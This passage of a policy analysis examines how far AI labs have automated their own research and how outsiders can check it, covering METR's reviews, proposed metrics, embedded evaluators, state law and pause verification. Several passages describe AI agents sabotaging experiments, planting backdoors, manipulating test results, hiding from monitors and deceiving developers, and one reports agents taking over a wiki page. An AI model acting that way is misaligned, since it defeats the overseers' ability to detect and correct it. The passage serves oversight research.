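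METR also thought Anthropic was wrong to focus on ruling out full automation, because AI could greatly speed up research before then. For example, people might still choose the direction while agents did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results. METR later found that Anthropic was working about twice as fast with people still involved in every important step, which supports this objection.

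Anthropic also treated a model's ability to do AI research as an early sign of what it could do in other fields where fast research could be dangerous. METR thinks this is probably right, because models may well automate AI research before fields such as weapons research. But Anthropic gave no argument for it, and a model that was useless to AI researchers might in principle still be dangerous in another field.

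Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low, because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and because people had used the model publicly for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of research. If METR had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed.

Most of that evidence didn't exist when Anthropic released the model. It also can't exist for a model that a lab uses only internally, and a lab would first automate its own research with such a model. METR didn't start its official review of Opus 4.6 until 6 March and finished it on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the review didn't cover.

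METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "<1% chance". It also wanted Anthropic to track measures that could give earlier warning, such as how quickly its algorithms become more efficient and how much it spends on research. METR examined such data when it worked inside the company in the autumn. For the February review, Anthropic had the right to remove sensitive information and to veto publication. It removed nothing, and METR wants future agreements to drop the veto.

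### Are the thresholds too vague to bind anyone?

Words such as "dramatically" and "substantially" give a lab a lot of room to interpret the threshold, and the lab that would have to slow down also decides whether it has crossed it. In August, Anthropic sounded much surer in its public report than in its private one that it was still below its twofold threshold.

OpenAI says it created its framework to help it recognise new capabilities and plan what to do as they emerge. On this account, a threshold can leave some cases unclear, as long as the company acts when it is unsure. In August, for example, it restricted GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic has admitted that it expects judgements like the one on Opus 4.6 to become "substantially more ambiguous", and it let METR publish a critical review.

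Precisely worded thresholds have problems too. If a lab had tied its threshold to a SWE-Bench score in late 2023, models would have passed it long ago, while people still ran the research. Labs could also avoid training their models for the test that would trigger the rule. Some room for judgement is therefore reasonable, but it makes the choice of who judges more important.

Self-assessment is easier to trust when the company accepts results that hurt its business. OpenAI has done this with cyberattacks, where a Critical rating led to restrictions that made its models less useful to customers. The High rating for self-improvement did much less harm to its business. A Critical rating for self-improvement would do the most, because the framework would require OpenAI to halt development until it had specified the safeguards. That could also conflict with the company's main research goal. If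 the automated researcher planned for March 2028 turns out to be better than human research scientists, it will meet the Critical threshold, and OpenAI will have a strong reason to conclude that it falls just short.

Some critics want a court to set the limit instead. EconoTimes reports that non-profits in California have sued five groups of AI developers to stop them from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to bar AI systems from "autonomously conducting or directing research" into such systems. The ban on autonomous research would apply whether or not the research had sped up, so a court wouldn't need to estimate any acceleration. It would still have to establish whether a person or an agent had directed a particular piece of research, and the labs hold most of the records that could show this.

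## What do labs disclose, and who can check it?

Labs choose what to publish about how they use AI in their research. In October 2026, Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how far the labs have automated that research. Anthropic has partly answered the question with an automation index, and OpenAI by asking its specialists where their main ideas came from. But each company chose its own questions and methods, so nobody can compare the figures.

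### Fourteen things to count

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that could supply the missing information. Some track how much research AI does. Others track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight a lab's research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow this gap because agents leave detailed logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's. It could also widen the gap because agents produce far more work to audit.

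One of the simplest metrics needs only the company's accounts:

capital share = 100 × computing costs for R&D / total R&D spending

As agents take over work from people, computing should make up a larger share of a lab's spending and salaries a smaller one, but other things can change computing's share too. If a lab spends $7 billion on computing and $3 billion on everything else, the share is 70%. If it then spends another $5 billion on one large training run, the share rises to 80%, although agents do no more of the work. If the price of computing halves instead, the share falls to 54%. The metric is more useful with a breakdown of computing by purpose, because automation should mainly increase what a lab spends on running agents.

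Another metric covers high-stakes decisions, such as approving a training run, dividing chips among teams or releasing a model. After each decision, staff would record whether AI had proposed the options, analysed the data or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes, as well as how crucial its contribution was and how they had supervised it. A rise would mean that agents had more influence over the next model and that their mistakes could do more damage. In the invented research team described earlier, the record would show whether the leader chose the problem or approved the agents' choice after a quick look. But staff may understate AI's role to protect their reputations, and a lab where AI makes many bad decisions would score as highly as one where it makes good ones.

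To find out whether human review works, a lab could take a random sample of agents' code changes and data analyses and record what kind of review each received, how serious any defects were, and whether reviewers caught them before the work went into use or someone found them only afterwards. If more serious defects got past reviewers, the oversight gap would be growing. However, a lab that searches harder will also find more defects. Checks that catch human errors well may also miss the kind that agents make, so a low defect rate doesn't mean that the work is sound.

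Chan and colleagues also propose that labs count the times an agent tried to subvert real research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, putting a backdoor in code or manipulating test results. For each incident, the lab would note how it was caught and whether the agent seemed to be pursuing a goal or had just misunderstood its instructions. More incidents would mean that agents needed closer supervision. But agents may get better at hiding their attempts, so the count could fall even as attempts rise. If monitors catch 80% of 50 attempts one year and 30% of 100 attempts the next, the number of reported incidents falls from 40 to 30.

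Most of these metrics show automation only after it has happened. They might also change very little when a lab hands its last human task to AI, even though that step could speed up progress dramatically. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading several metrics together. For instance, they would worry more about a growing role for AI in major decisions if the defect rate were also rising.

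The labs would collect most of the data themselves, and a lab that feared regulation could understate how much it had automated. Some of the data is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into industry totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they would hide a lab that was far ahead of the others.

### What labs have volunteered

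OpenAI thinks the law should require AI companies, itself included, to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Its September announcement doesn't say which measures the law should require. If each company could choose, OpenAI could report how long its agents run, and Anthropic could report the share of its tasks that are automated. Both would comply, but the public still wouldn't know how fast either company's models were improving.

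In September, Anthropic published two other measures alongside its automation index, including how much of its agents' activity it monitors. This is useful, but a lab can monitor everything and still miss what matters. Chan and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which staff tell an agent to sabotage research in a safe copy of the lab's systems and count how often the monitors detect it.

The other measure is the share of research computing that Anthropic spends on safety, which was about 6% overall and about 12% for AI-driven work. AI-driven work therefore seems to lean more towards safety, which modestly supports the labs' argument that automated researchers can help with alignment. But shares can mislead. If a lab's computing power triples and safety's share falls from 6% to 4%, safety research gets twice as much computing while everything else gets about three times as much.

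A lab also has to decide what counts as safety work. OpenAI says most of the computing for its Astra-class reinforcement-learning experiments between 20 July and 6 August was meant to test safety and security improvements. Another company might have classed the same runs as ordinary training.

Voluntary reporting is least reliable when the news is bad. Fortune (2026) reported that, days before OpenAI described its research in such detail, evidence emerged of an incident that the company had not disclosed, in which a swarm of its agents took over a page on a German wiki. A published count of subversion incidents would be of little use if a lab could leave out cases like this.

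### Evaluators inside the labs

Outsiders can check a lab's figures only if they can see the records behind them. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic is paying Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

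More than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations set a stricter standard in an open letter published the same day, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the labs, and no payments that depend on what they find. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has an interest in the industry's success even if its fee doesn't depend on the findings.

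Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, though it reserved the right to approve reports by firms new to it. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports. The labs do have a reason for caution, because competitors can learn how to build a risky model from the details that explain why it is risky.

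On 15 October, Anthropic announced new terms with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, a clear improvement on the February review, when it could have stopped publication. It can still demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

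But METR's staff are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. If an agent redesigned the architecture of its successor, the evaluators couldn't inspect the design, even though it would be one of the most important contributions an agent could make.

Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is creating three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

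How much the public gains from METR's access will depend on the redaction rules. Redactions removed most of the best evidence from METR's November study of Anthropic's acceleration, a separate project. If Anthropic applies the new rules similarly, readers will know that METR objects to a cut but still won't be able to judge the evidence.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It presents them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so evaluators may get more access later.

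Evaluators also need staff who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but one of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. METR has proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff, which would help only if staff trusted that the interviews were private.

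### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act deals most directly with models that a lab uses itself. Each large frontier developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including risks "resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms" (quoted in Chan et al.). It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets.

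The Act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state should therefore learn of the worst incidents that Chan and colleagues want to count, but the public may not, because the Act exempts these reports from California's public records law.

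New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and much of its framework comes from California's law. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

The European Union's AI Act mainly covers models on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on sale. Providers of the most capable models the Act covers, which it calls models with systemic risk, must assess and reduce risks from development as well as use.

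It is less clear whether the Act's obligations apply to a research agent that a lab never sells. The Act's recitals explain the law but aren't binding by themselves. According to one, the obligations shouldn't apply to a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others. A regulator could argue that an agent is essential if it builds the company's next product. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

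None of these provisions requires a lab to report how much of its research is done by AI or how fast its models are improving, so a lab could describe its risk management in full and leave out both. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that transparency is no longer enough and that governments need to do more. It lists automated research as something that could amplify the other risks from AI, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

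### How would anyone know that a lab had slowed down?

Lab employees discussed the pace of AI development in a July 2026 letter. In September, Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says* (2026). Checking whether a lab has slowed down requires deciding what to measure.

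OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra in August show how much that choice matters. As described earlier, Astra-class models lost 59.2% of their computing power in a week, and about 85% of that went to other models. This raised the other models' computing power by 17.2%, so Astra-class models must have been using about a quarter of the total in the workloads OpenAI analysed. Out of every 100 chips, Astra-class models lost about 15 and other models gained about 13, so the total fell by only about 2%.

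An inspector who looked only at Astra would have reported a sharp slowdown, while one who looked at the total would have reported almost none. The effect on OpenAI's progress was probably somewhere in between, since researchers presumably had reasons to prefer Astra for the experiments they moved. The data also covers only some reinforcement-learning workloads, so it can't show what happened to pretraining or to the agents that help researchers.

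IFP, a think tank, proposes a definition of pacing that accounts for this shifting. Policymakers would first specify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A lab that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move computing power and staff to new applications of AI, to making models safer or to making society more resilient. The policy is meant to shift chips to these uses, so inspectors would need a breakdown of computing by purpose to check that the chips went there. But a lab could relabel its work. Making a research agent more reliable, for example, is safety research that also produces a better research agent.

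Anthropic says it would expect to join a verified joint pause, but compliance with one would be even harder to check. Inspectors might be able to detect a very large training run from the number of chips it uses. But if the pause covered only those runs, agents could keep looking for better training methods in small experiments. A lab that found a 4x compute multiplier during the pause could resume with a training run as effective as one that would previously have needed four times the compute. The developers would therefore have to agree on whether the pause covers small experiments and the use of research agents, and give inspectors records detailed enough to check compliance.

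The inspectors would also have to apply the same definitions at every lab. In October, labs and evaluators discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, according to The Indian Express. That would help protect trade secrets, but nobody would then see two competitors' records side by side, as a verified pause would require.
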